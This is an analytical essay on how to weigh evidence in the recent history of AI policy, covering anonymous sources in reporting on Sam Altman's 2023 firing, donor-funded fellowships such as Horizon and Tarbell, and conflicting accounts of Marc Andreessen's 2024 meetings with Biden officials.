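Farrow and Marantz's investigation, published in April 2026, runs to more than 17,000 words and deals at length with why the board fired Altman in November 2023, about two weeks after Bletchley. They interviewed well over a hundred people over 18 months, and Altman talked to Farrow for many hours. Their evidence also included documents; Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos compiled by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

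Other parts rest on people whom the reporters describe only by their position, and these descriptions are worth reading closely. After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale investigated his dismissal but gave its findings orally. OpenAI published a statement of about 800 words. Farrow asked who had heard the full briefing, and Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A source whom Farrow describes as a "person with direct knowledge of the situation" called this a lie.

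"Direct knowledge" suggests a director, a lawyer or someone else who would know whether the briefings took place. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether the person has a grudge. Only Altman has direct knowledge of what he believed, and Farrow allows that Altman may have been misinformed. The source is therefore better evidence that the statement was false than that Altman lied.

A senior Microsoft executive told the reporters that there was a small but real chance of Altman being remembered as a swindler on the level of Bernie Madoff. Farrow took this as a comment on the scale of the alleged deception, not an accusation of the same crimes. The remark is an opinion about the future, so it seems to fail the first of the Associated Press conditions. But it does show how far trust had broken down between OpenAI and its largest partner, especially as Farrow says that others at Microsoft found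 it unsurprising. When The Verge's interviewer repeated the quotation, he added a contrast with Steve Jobs that Farrow said was not in it. To correct the interviewer, the executive would have had to give up anonymity.

Farrow also investigated lurid allegations about Altman's private life that prominent executives had told him as fact. He spent months on them and found no corroboration, and he describes Elon Musk and his associates as promoting dossiers that did not withstand his scrutiny. Plenty of people were repeating the story at Silicon Valley parties, but they may have amounted to a single hostile source in the calculation.

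Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial within weeks of the article, and people who had been described in print now spoke under their own names. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Helen Toner, a former director, testified to a pattern involving his "honesty and candor". Altman denied being dishonest. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board.

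The trial confirmed that Sutskever's memo was real and that several senior colleagues distrusted Altman for the reasons the magazine gave. It didn't establish that Altman had lied. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it never ruled on the merits of his complaint. The testimony also didn't settle a dispute over the board's records. Farrow reports that a director who seemingly wanted to vote against turning OpenAI into a for-profit company was recorded as abstaining, which OpenAI disputes.

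### Reading someone's mind from outside

Sutskever's deposition also provides a small test of Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal article on Altman's firing. A lawyer showed him the article and read him two sentences about his state of mind. Sutskever said he had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had.

According to the first sentence, Sutskever had been waiting until the board's make-up would allow Altman's removal. He agreed, and explained that he had needed a majority who were not obviously friendly with Altman. According to the second, he had expected employees to cheer the firing and was astounded when they did not. He corrected this, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

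Two sentences are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Sutskever was recalling his feelings almost two years later. Still, the result is what one might expect. He had discussed removing Altman with other people, who could report it accurately, but someone else could more easily exaggerate his expectations about the staff.

There isn't much systematic evidence on whether anonymous claims are less accurate than named ones. One common way to measure a newspaper's accuracy is to send its articles to the people named in them and ask for corrections, which doesn't work for people the articles don't name. Researchers have more often studied whether readers believe anonymous sources, and the results conflict. Ron Smith published *Impact of Unnamed Sources on Credibility Not Certain* in 2007, and Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson published an experiment titled *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility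 of All Stories* in 2009.

In December 2015 the New York Times relied on an anonymous source to report, wrongly, that one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting had posted openly about jihad on social media. The paper already allowed anonymous sources only as a "last resort", but its public editor, quoted in iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect ‘Integrity’*, complained that it often did not follow this policy. So readers of an AI exposé should not assume that its editors applied every published rule.

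### What a ban would cost

Some newspapers refuse anonymous sources altogether. In a 2005 survey reported in the Sun Journal, editors at 103 of the 419 American papers that replied said they never allowed them. Nearly all of these papers served small or mid-sized markets, where reporters presumably have less need of sources inside the FBI. Reporters on national politics would lose much more from such a ban. The Washington Post's secret Watergate source, whose identity became public just before the survey came out, was an FBI official.

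NPR (2025) argues that without anonymity some important stories would go unreported, because people with vital information fear losing their jobs or going to prison. The WilmerHale inquiry is an example from AI. When a company keeps findings out of writing, there is no report to leak or subpoena, so outsiders can learn what happened only from people who were there. Insisting on documents or named witnesses would reward the company for leaving no record.

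An unnamed source still can't settle a question that the source was in no position to answer. Farrow told The Verge that Altman had helped the Biden administration craft its executive order on AI. If true, that would support the company explanation of the 2023 turn, but Farrow didn't say in the interview how he knew. The people he describes there are mostly OpenAI insiders, Microsoft executives and investors. They could know what Altman said to them about regulation, and perhaps what he sent to Washington. The officials who drafted the order would know whether any of it changed the order.

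## What happens when advocates and funders write or pay for the history?

Advocates and their donors have written a good part of the history of AI policy. They know things that a source inside OpenAI or Microsoft would not, such as who wrote a briefing, which proposals an official turned down and who introduced whom. Some published such details at the time. In an announcement that seems to date from 2022, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, named the 15 people in the first class of its Technology Policy Fellowship and said where each would work. Ten specialised in AI and five in biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress.

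The list suggests that the money paid for more than warnings of AI catastrophe. One of the AI fellows had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity, and another had worked on bias in AI for the Census Bureau.

An organisation that raises money has to persuade donors that its work changed something. It may regret that claim later if a reporter or a hostile politician quotes it as proof of hidden influence. It can satisfy both donors and the press without lying by describing its results to donors and its procedures to the press.

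### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains experts in AI and biosecurity and helps them get temporary posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was its initial funder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, which describes Horizon as a "pipeline of tech-savvy public servants".

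Accounts written for donors give more numbers. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends Horizon to them in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It reported more than 50 placements and a 100% placement rate, and said that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service. By the end of 2025 Horizon itself was claiming more. It wrote in its annual review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that its programmes had "made possible" over 150 people's moves into technology policy in three years.

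Critics also emphasize how many fellows Horizon has placed. The conservative Washington Examiner wrote that Horizon had deployed "a small army of fellows", in an article headlined *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and POLITICO told a similar story in 2023. So both Horizon's admirers and its critics have a reason to treat a filled post as a changed policy, though filling a post doesn't prove that policy changed.

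In fairness to Horizon, its supporters don't promise donors any particular law. Founders Pledge told donors that better expertise guards against both too much and too little regulation, which is roughly the same argument one would give a skeptical reporter.

Open Philanthropy's tone varied more. In the 2022 announcement it wrote of "our fellows". In March 2025 its chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that its early grants were now old enough to show "material signs of our impact in the world" (Berger, 2025). He was describing all of its programmes, not just AI. He also wrote that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was approaching the level of spending its founders had in mind. Any grantmaker whose main funder is nearing that point has a reason to impress other donors.

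Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that critical articles in POLITICO had bothered Open Philanthropy. It hired more political communications staff, and in November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its communications director, Naina Bajekal, told Tani that its belief in both the benefits and the unprecedented risks of AI was "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

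Foundations also had broader reasons for caution. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *100-Plus Foundations Stand United as White House Goes on the Attack* recounts that, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, news reports suggested the Trump administration might try to revoke the tax exemptions of groups it accused of supporting terrorism. This doesn't explain the new name, but a foundation in that climate has little to gain by publicizing its allies in Washington.

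### A funder looks back on 2023

Open Philanthropy both took part in the 2023 turn and observed it. Moskovitz signed the extinction statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, and the foundation was paying for advisers in Washington. In March 2024 it published its own review of the year, Berger's (2024) *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*.

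Berger posted an outline of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum under his username, albrgr (2024). He wrote that a "chaotic macro environment" had led Open Philanthropy to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks. The phrase could refer to the foundation's finances as well as progress in AI. Either way, he described a funder reacting to events in the same period as governments. His account fits poorly with any history in which donors planned the whole turn, but it is compatible with the advocacy explanation, which depends on work done before 2023.

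Berger also included a section on lessons learned, with three headings: moving faster on lead exposure, Wytham Abbey (an English manor house that one of the foundation's grants had helped buy), and "hiring more aggressively" for work on catastrophic risks.

Historians give extra weight to a *statement against interest*, a claim that harms the person who makes it and is therefore less likely to be invented. But some admissions do less harm than others. Someone who says they should have hired faster also implies that the work deserved more staff. An admission about a manor house is harder to turn into an appeal for funds. Effective altruists also tend to admire people who publish their mistakes, so an admission can raise the writer's standing among them.

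Founders Pledge made a more useful admission when it recommended Horizon, saying it was "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect of the fellowships on fellows' careers. Anyone who only wanted to promote Horizon would have left that out. Max Tegmark's remark that he had not expected the pause letter to stop the companies is harder to classify, because he concedes that the letter didn't bring about a pause while implying that this wasn't a failure.

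### Why impact claims are so hard to check

Horizon says that it made 150 career moves possible. This is a *counterfactual claim* because it depends on what would have happened without Horizon, which nobody can observe. If 60% of the fellows would have entered technology policy anyway, Horizon added 60 people, not 150. If 90% would have, it added 15. These percentages are invented, but the true one could easily be high, since the fellows are well qualified and applied because they wanted this kind of work.

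Asking the fellows whether they would have entered policy without Horizon doesn't help much, because they have reason to be grateful and don't know either. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would provide a better estimate. If Horizon has kept its rankings of applicants, a researcher could find out how many of them ended up in policy anyway.

A placement count only measures careers. To connect a fellow's career to the 2023 turn, a historian would have to show that the office wouldn't have hired someone else with similar views, that the fellow gave advice the office wouldn't otherwise have heard, and that the advice changed the outcome. If each of these had an independent one-in-three chance of being true, all three would be true about 4% of the time. A programme with 150 fellows might still have a few such successes, and they could matter a lot, but a historian couldn't tell from a placement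 count which fellows were responsible.

Credit can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose a fellow did get a clause into a bill, and doing so required a grant, a training programme and a willing senator. The funder, the trainer and the senator could each say truthfully that the clause would not exist without them. Someone who adds up a movement's impact reports will therefore overestimate what the movement did, even if every report is honest.

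### The Tarbell Center and NBC News

Funders can also pay the people who write about events. The best-documented dispute over this concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Its main programme is a one-year fellowship, which works as follows, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*:

1. Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell, and then interviews with newsrooms.
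2. The successful ones spend about three months on a course in AI and journalism with a curriculum that Tarbell has designed.
3. They work as reporters in a newsroom for nine months, sometimes with an extension of a year. Salaries now run from $75,000 to $120,000, and higher for senior fellows.

Tarbell pays its fellows' salaries while they work as reporters in host newsrooms, which have included Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, The Guardian and the Los Angeles Times. The class grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner.

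Coefficient Giving is Tarbell's largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on AI risk, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists funders whose views on extinction are less obvious, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The text of a $999,000 Open Philanthropy grant, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, places the money for the fellowship under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

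In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. The story's author was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the nonprofits in the story was the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, the company was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure of the connection.

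OpenAI had a point, because NBC should have told readers on the first day that a group in the story helps to fund the organisation that pays its author. But the omission doesn't make the story wrong. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* noted that the San Francisco Standard had also reported that OpenAI sent subpoenas to its critics. The Standard is now one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms too, so it is not an ideal outside check. Better support came from Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, and nobody has suggested that Tarbell paid him. He defended the company's right to take part in debates over regulation but publicly warned against tactics that "make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

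Crosson defended the arrangement, saying that a strict firewall separates Tarbell's funding from its fellows' work and that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at NBC News, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows, but would not discuss it on the record. OpenAI declined to comment. Tani's own employer, Semafor, took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters on an ideological organisation's payroll.

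### What Tarbell tells its donors

Tarbell has described its influence more boldly when asking for money. In a 2025 appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, the Tarbell Center said it was "shaping the broader media conversation on AI". It said newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough, mostly for reasons of money and staffing, but also because journalists were sceptical that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or threaten society. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who deeply understood such risks. In an earlier appeal Tarbell hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029, and on Manifund the target was 10,000 by 2030.

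These statements are compatible with what Crosson told Semafor. Tarbell can leave every assignment to the editors and still change coverage by choosing the fellows and what they read before they start. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that Tarbell had "already exercised its influence through the selection of fellowship winners". The firewall doesn't cover selection, but newsrooms also interview the candidates, so Tarbell can't place whomever it likes.

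Tarbell also told its donors that only 42% of its full-time alumni had so far moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, a figure it could have left out. It is more informative than Horizon's 100% because a reader can tell what would count as failure.

In a comment under the appeal, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety research organisation, recommended a $10,000 donation. He said Tarbell's reporters had often asked him better questions than their senior colleagues and made fewer factual errors. He stressed that he did not mean they represented his opinion. He may well be right about their work, but he was recommending money for reporters who interview him as a source. Tarbell later returned all $28,650 it had raised on Manifund because the site had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The sum was small, and Tarbell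 cared more about avoiding an embarrassing association.

The sums are now larger. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that in October 2026 Tarbell pledged $10 million for newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. NPR's *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000, and an NPR desk on power and influence received $250,000. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with it before. Still, an editor who depends on $480,000 from Tarbell has more to lose than one who hosts a fellow for nine months.

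Roose counted the signatories of the extinction statement in a May 2023 article. The grant to his podcast came more than three years later, so it can't have affected that article, but it will be part of his position if he looks back on 2023 now. Tarbell had only seven fellows in 2024, so its money can't account for much of the overall coverage during the 2023 turn, though it may have more effect on how people remember that turn.

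### Money from other sides

OpenAI pays news organisations as well. In October 2024, it and Microsoft each committed $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits to a programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. Nieman Lab lists five metropolitan news organisations that would each hire an AI fellow for two years. The fellows work on projects such as archive search, transcription and advertising analytics, and don't report on AI companies. In 2023, OpenAI had already announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit newsrooms. In September 2026, it pledged another $10 million to the Lenfest programme, up to half of it in credits, according to *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program* (Blake, 2026).

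Tarbell pays for reporters who cover AI, while OpenAI pays for newsrooms to use it. OpenAI's money is therefore less likely to affect any single article, but a publisher that has built its archive search on a company's software has a reason not to annoy that company. In a statement carried by OpenAI (2024), the institute's chief executive, Jim Friedlich, said he hoped the programme would help newsrooms "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions". He may only have meant that they should recommend useful tools to other publishers, but it is still odd for a newspaper to accept "advocate" as a description of what a donor's money will help it do.

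The safeguards are much the same on both sides. Under the American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy*, donors agree to respect the editorial independence of the newsrooms the project supports, and Tarbell makes essentially the same promise. A reader who trusts only one of these promises needs a reason other than dislike of the donor. The Seattle Times has worked with both sides, as one of the first five organisations in the Lenfest programme and as a Tarbell partner newsroom.

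Licensing deals, in which AI companies pay to use publishers' articles, can be bigger than any of these grants. Axel Springer, which owns POLITICO, signed a three-year deal worth roughly $13 million a year, according to The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*. One year of that deal is worth more than Tarbell plans to give newsrooms by the end of 2027. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation could outspend them all, with assets of about $130 billion according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

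Investors have stakes in the press too. In late 2024 The Free Press, an American publication, interviewed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen about his support for Donald Trump. In the introduction to the interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, the editors disclosed that Andreessen and his wife "were small, seed investors in The Free Press". But they also promised an account of "how President Biden tried to kill tech and control AI", which presented Andreessen's accusation about recent AI policy as fact. The investment need not be the cause. Andreessen may have invested because he already liked what the publication's editor, Bari Weiss, was going to publish.

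In February 2026 The Guardian launched "Reworked", a series on how AI is changing work, with support from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The network had announced in April 2024 that it held nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic. *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that The Guardian did not mention the shares at first and later added a note that left out the size of the holding. The Daily Caller is a conservative outlet critical of The Guardian, and the article dates the network's founding about 20 years too late, but it quotes The Guardian's own note, which confirms the shareholding. The Guardian says the series is completely independent of its funders.

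It isn't obvious which way the Omidyar Network's interests would push such a series. The shares gain from enthusiasm about AI, but the network has spent years criticising the technology industry and capitalism in general, as Inside Philanthropy's *Omidyar’s Latest Effort to “Reimagine Capitalism”* describes. A critic could therefore allege bias in either an optimistic or a pessimistic article.

Donors also pay for reporting on AI's present harms, which some critics say talk of extinction crowds out. The Pulitzer Center offers journalists up to $25,000 to investigate AI in policing, health care, hiring and welfare, according to Otoibhi's *Pulitzer Center opens applications for AI Accountability Fellowships*. Tarbell's topics overlap with these more than its critics might expect. In 2026 it asked for proposals on AI companies, policy, government and military uses, jobs and China, as well as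 explainers, according to Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*. None of these topics is specifically about catastrophic risk, though several could include it.

### Did the money change what anyone wrote?

Funding almost certainly changes how much journalists write about a subject. AP decides where to seek foundation money partly by asking which stories it could tell "better and more frequently" with more funds, and AJI, the institute behind the Washington news site NOTUS, accepts donations for particular topics while keeping control of the coverage. It is much harder to know whether a reporter would have written the same article if someone else had paid for it. Tarbell might have changed its fellows' views, or it might have funded people who already held them.

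The Washington Examiner seems to have published the only review of what the fellows wrote. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics in the 2025 class's articles. It gave no counts or comparison with other reporters on the same beat, so we can't tell whether the fellows covered these topics unusually often. It also treated stories about cheating, deepfakes, bias and the energy use of data centres as evidence of effective altruists' concerns. By that standard, much of Hao's reporting would qualify. The Examiner itself mentioned that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every reporter a reason to write them, regardless of funding.

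Other critics focus on how much funders spend. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* puts Tarbell's average spending at more than $7,600 for each article it supports, and treats this as the cost of buying fear. But an optimistic article might have cost the same, so the average alone doesn't show that the money bought fear.

A proper test would compare funded work with something else. Several comparisons are possible.

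| Comparison | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same reporter before, during and after the funding | Whether the articles change when the payer does | Reporters also gain experience and change beats |
| Fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place | What the fellowship does to people with similar views | Tarbell would have to share its rankings, and the classes are small |
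| Host newsrooms and similar newsrooms without a fellow | Whether total coverage changed | Newsrooms that accept fellows may already be more interested in AI risk |
| Funded articles about the donors and about their opponents | Whether reporters go easy on the people who pay | Few such articles exist |
| Emails and successive drafts | Whether a funder asked for changes | Newsrooms rarely release them |

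Comparing newsrooms shows why the Examiner's method can't work. Suppose, again using invented figures, that articles about catastrophic risk rose from 10% to 16% of AI coverage in newsrooms that took a fellow. If the share also rose from 10% to 14% in newsrooms without one, most of the increase came from the news, and the fellows can account for only about two of the six points. The people who classify the articles should also not know which ones Tarbell paid for.

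Tarbell funded Kai Williams's writing for the newsletter Understanding AI until the newsletter's owner began paying him from subscriptions, as the newsletter announced in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*. A researcher could compare his articles from before and after the change in funding. One reporter's work would prove little, but other Tarbell alumni have moved to ordinary newsroom jobs, and their articles are public.

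No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons for AI journalism, or for scholarship, which needs them too. Most of Open Philanthropy's first fellows went to think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment, where readers are more likely to notice the institution's name than who pays a fellow's salary. Without such comparisons, the claim that donors bought the coverage and the claim that firewalls kept them from influencing it are both untested.

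Finding someone neutral may not be easy. When Tani asked a leading expert on media ethics about Tarbell's arrangement, the expert declined to comment, saying that ties to one of the organisations had left them "conflicted out".

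## How should conflicting memories of the same events be read?

In a December 2024 interview with The Free Press, a publication he had helped to fund, the investor Marc Andreessen described meetings he had with Biden administration officials that May. He said they had told him not to fund AI startups, because the government would control the field through two or three companies. Sam Altman said he had heard nothing of the kind from the same administration. Nobody has published a recording or an official note of the meetings, so readers have only memories as evidence.

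The meetings came six months after Bletchley, so they can't have caused the 2023 turn. But people cite them as evidence of what the Biden team had wanted all along. If Andreessen is right, the administration's private aims went far beyond the reporting rules in its executive order.

### What Andreessen and Horowitz say they heard

Andreessen runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz, who also took part in the meetings. Both men have told the story several times, and their wording has changed.

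They gave the first public version in July 2024, on their firm's podcast, while explaining why they were backing Donald Trump. Horowitz said White House officials "know that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies will be able to build big models. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the passage at length. Taken literally, the statement is a forecast about the market, and many people with no wish to control anything made the same forecast because training the largest models costs so much.

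In November, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had warned against even starting such companies. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him as saying "there's just no way that they can succeed", which is still a forecast, and then "there's no way that we're going to permit that", which is a ban.

By December the ban had become Andreessen's main point. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration*, he told Bari Weiss of The Free Press that "They actually said flat out to us" not to fund AI startups, which were "not going to be allowed to exist". He said officials would wrap two or three big companies in a "government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did. The cocoon phrase is Andreessen's own, since he interrupted himself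 there to say he was paraphrasing. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media-monitoring group, later left out that remark and printed the passage as the officials' own words.

The part about mathematics has changed least. Fortune (2024) reported it in July, two months after the meetings. Horowitz gave a fuller version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), where he recalls telling a White House official that AI is maths, so restricting models would mean outlawing maths. By his account, the official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and said that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work is still classified.

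Andreessen told Weiss about the same exchange but remembered making the argument about maths himself. Perhaps both men made it. Their agreement on the official's answer is some evidence of what the official said, but they are business partners who first told the story publicly together, so they aren't independent witnesses.

The official was right about the history, since Congress made nuclear weapons information secret by law in 1946. But saying "we can do that" doesn't mean that anyone planned to do it. Horowitz went on to wonder whether secrecy had held back fundamental physics ever since, but admitted that he didn't know what the government had done.

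### Who was there, and who disagrees

On the July podcast, Horowitz named three officials he and Andreessen had met: Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. They had also asked to see Biden but didn't get a meeting. Horowitz did not say which of the three, if any, made the disputed remarks. TechCrunch reports that Andreessen described "radicalized" young staff, which doesn't sound like any of them. Even *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True?* (2024), by a sympathetic blogger at Power Line, called the Rogan interview "not at all clear" on whether Andreessen had attended meetings where someone laid out such a plan, or who that person was.

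No government official seems to have given a public account of the conversation. Sullivan said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that he had met the heads of all the leading AI companies, as well as sceptics, academics and investors. He also thought it "very hard" to dictate rules when nobody knew where the technology was going. That view is hard to reconcile with a plan to lock the field down, though he was speaking more than six months after he left the White House. The officials' silence is weak evidence either way, because they may have had something to hide or may have seen no gain in arguing with a billionaire about a private meeting.

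Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported that Weiss put Andreessen's claim to Altman in an interview soon afterwards. Altman answered that he had been in meetings with officials and other AI companies and had never heard of such a plan. He was talking about his own meetings, and there is no sign that he attended Andreessen's, so officials could have told the investor something they didn't tell Altman.

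Altman had a reason to deny any government plan to protect two or three companies, since OpenAI would surely have been one of them. But agreeing with Andreessen would have pleased the incoming administration, and Altman had just promised $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticised Biden's approach to AI in the same interview. His denial is decent evidence that officials weren't offering the leading companies a deal, but much weaker evidence about what one official said to Andreessen.

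### Andreessen's interests and expectations

Andreessen's firm had money in Mistral, Character.AI and Elon Musk's xAI, so a ban on AI startups would have hurt it badly. That would have given him reason both to exaggerate the danger and to listen carefully.

He was also explaining an unusual political choice. He had supported Democratic presidential candidates in most elections since 1996 before giving at least $4.5 million to groups backing Trump, according to The Free Press. When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, he replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" In July he had also given other reasons, including Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains, which he said would mean that "venture capital just ends". Attributing the endorsement to one shocking meeting makes a better story and makes the endorsement look less self-interested.

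When Andreessen spoke to Weiss, he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida estate and helping to interview candidates for government jobs. His account supported people he was working with. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog that opposes the industry's influence, says that Andreessen and his allies also urged Trump to rescind Biden's order on AI, which Trump did on his first day in office.

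Techdirt's writer, who plainly dislikes both investors, found no sign that they regretted their endorsement after the Trump administration restricted the release of powerful models in 2026. This casts some doubt on how much the fear of government control explains their choice, but it has no bearing on what an official said in May 2024.

Andreessen's June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, had already warned of a cartel of government-approved AI companies that regulators would protect from startups. Eleven months later, he left a meeting believing that officials had described one. His early warning may have been right, but someone who already expects a cartel is more likely to hear "only a few companies will matter" as "only a few companies will be allowed".

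In Fortune's *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations* (2023), Andreessen described how a conversation with the same official goes differently once someone mentions China. An investor who remembers only half of such a conversation could report that half accurately and still misjudge the policy.

Public statements from the time suggest a milder policy. In January 2024 the White House (2024) said the executive order would give smaller AI companies access to computing power, and promised to apply competition law to new industries. Weeks after the disputed meetings, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". He also said that private companies had invented modern AI, unlike nuclear technology, which government had built. These statements don't prove Andreessen wrong, because officials sometimes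 say one thing in public and another in private. But they do mean that a claim about secret policy needs more evidence than one side's memory of a meeting.

### Did the Biden staff go to Anthropic?

The story came back on 1 March 2026. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's interview and added that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone straight to Anthropic when the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America counted nearly 60 million views. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use. (Sacks has also accused the company of seeking regulatory capture, a charge he repeated later that month in MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot to Impede AI* (2026).)

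Several former Biden officials did go to Anthropic:

- Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy at the National Security Council.
- Elizabeth Kelly worked on the executive order at the White House and then ran the US AI Safety Institute. She joined Anthropic in March 2025.
- Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee came from the National Security Council.
- Joel Meyer came from the Department of Homeland Security, where he worked on its first AI task force.

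The first two names come from The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, which also describes Buchanan as an adviser to the company. The others come from Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Varnham O'Regan writes in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the hiring had annoyed Trump's AI officials long before Sacks's post. By June 2025 Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job.

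Sacks pointed to a real pattern but left out the comparison. The Revolving Door Project counted more than 100 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry by August 2026, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. Not all of them had worked on AI in government. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, which is critical of Biden's record, looked at 35 former staffers who had, and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks.

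The word "those" causes a bigger problem because it suggests that the officials in Andreessen's story were the ones who moved to Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America wrote as if Sacks had established this, but Andreessen hasn't named the officials who spoke, and nobody has shown that Chhabra, Kelly or the others were in the room. Of the three officials Horowitz did name, Sullivan went to Harvard and Raimondo helps lead a nonprofit that has partnered with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

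The hiring is also weak evidence about the meeting, because AI companies would want people who know how Washington works whether or not an official had once told an investor to stay out of the field. Sacks's "True" adds no evidence unless he had his own source for what was said.

| Claim | Who supports it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz met senior officials | Both men, who name three | Nobody seems to dispute it |
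| An official said the government could restrict the maths behind AI | Both men, since July 2024 | Plausible, but the speaker and exact words are unknown |
| Officials expected only a few companies to matter | Both men | Plausible, and a common opinion at the time |
| Officials told them not to fund AI startups, which would not be allowed | Andreessen, in November and December 2024 | Unproven |
| This was the administration's policy | Andreessen's inference | Unproven, and at odds with its public statements |
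| The officials who said it went to Anthropic | Sacks's implication | Unproven, although other Biden staff did go there |

One reading fits most of the evidence without assuming that anyone lied. In this reading, an official told two investors, perhaps bluntly, that small companies couldn't compete at the frontier and that the government would work closely with the few that could. When the investors objected, the official pointed out that Washington had restricted dangerous knowledge before. The investors heard a threat, and it became more definite as Andreessen retold it. But this reading is also a guess, and an official may really have threatened a ban.

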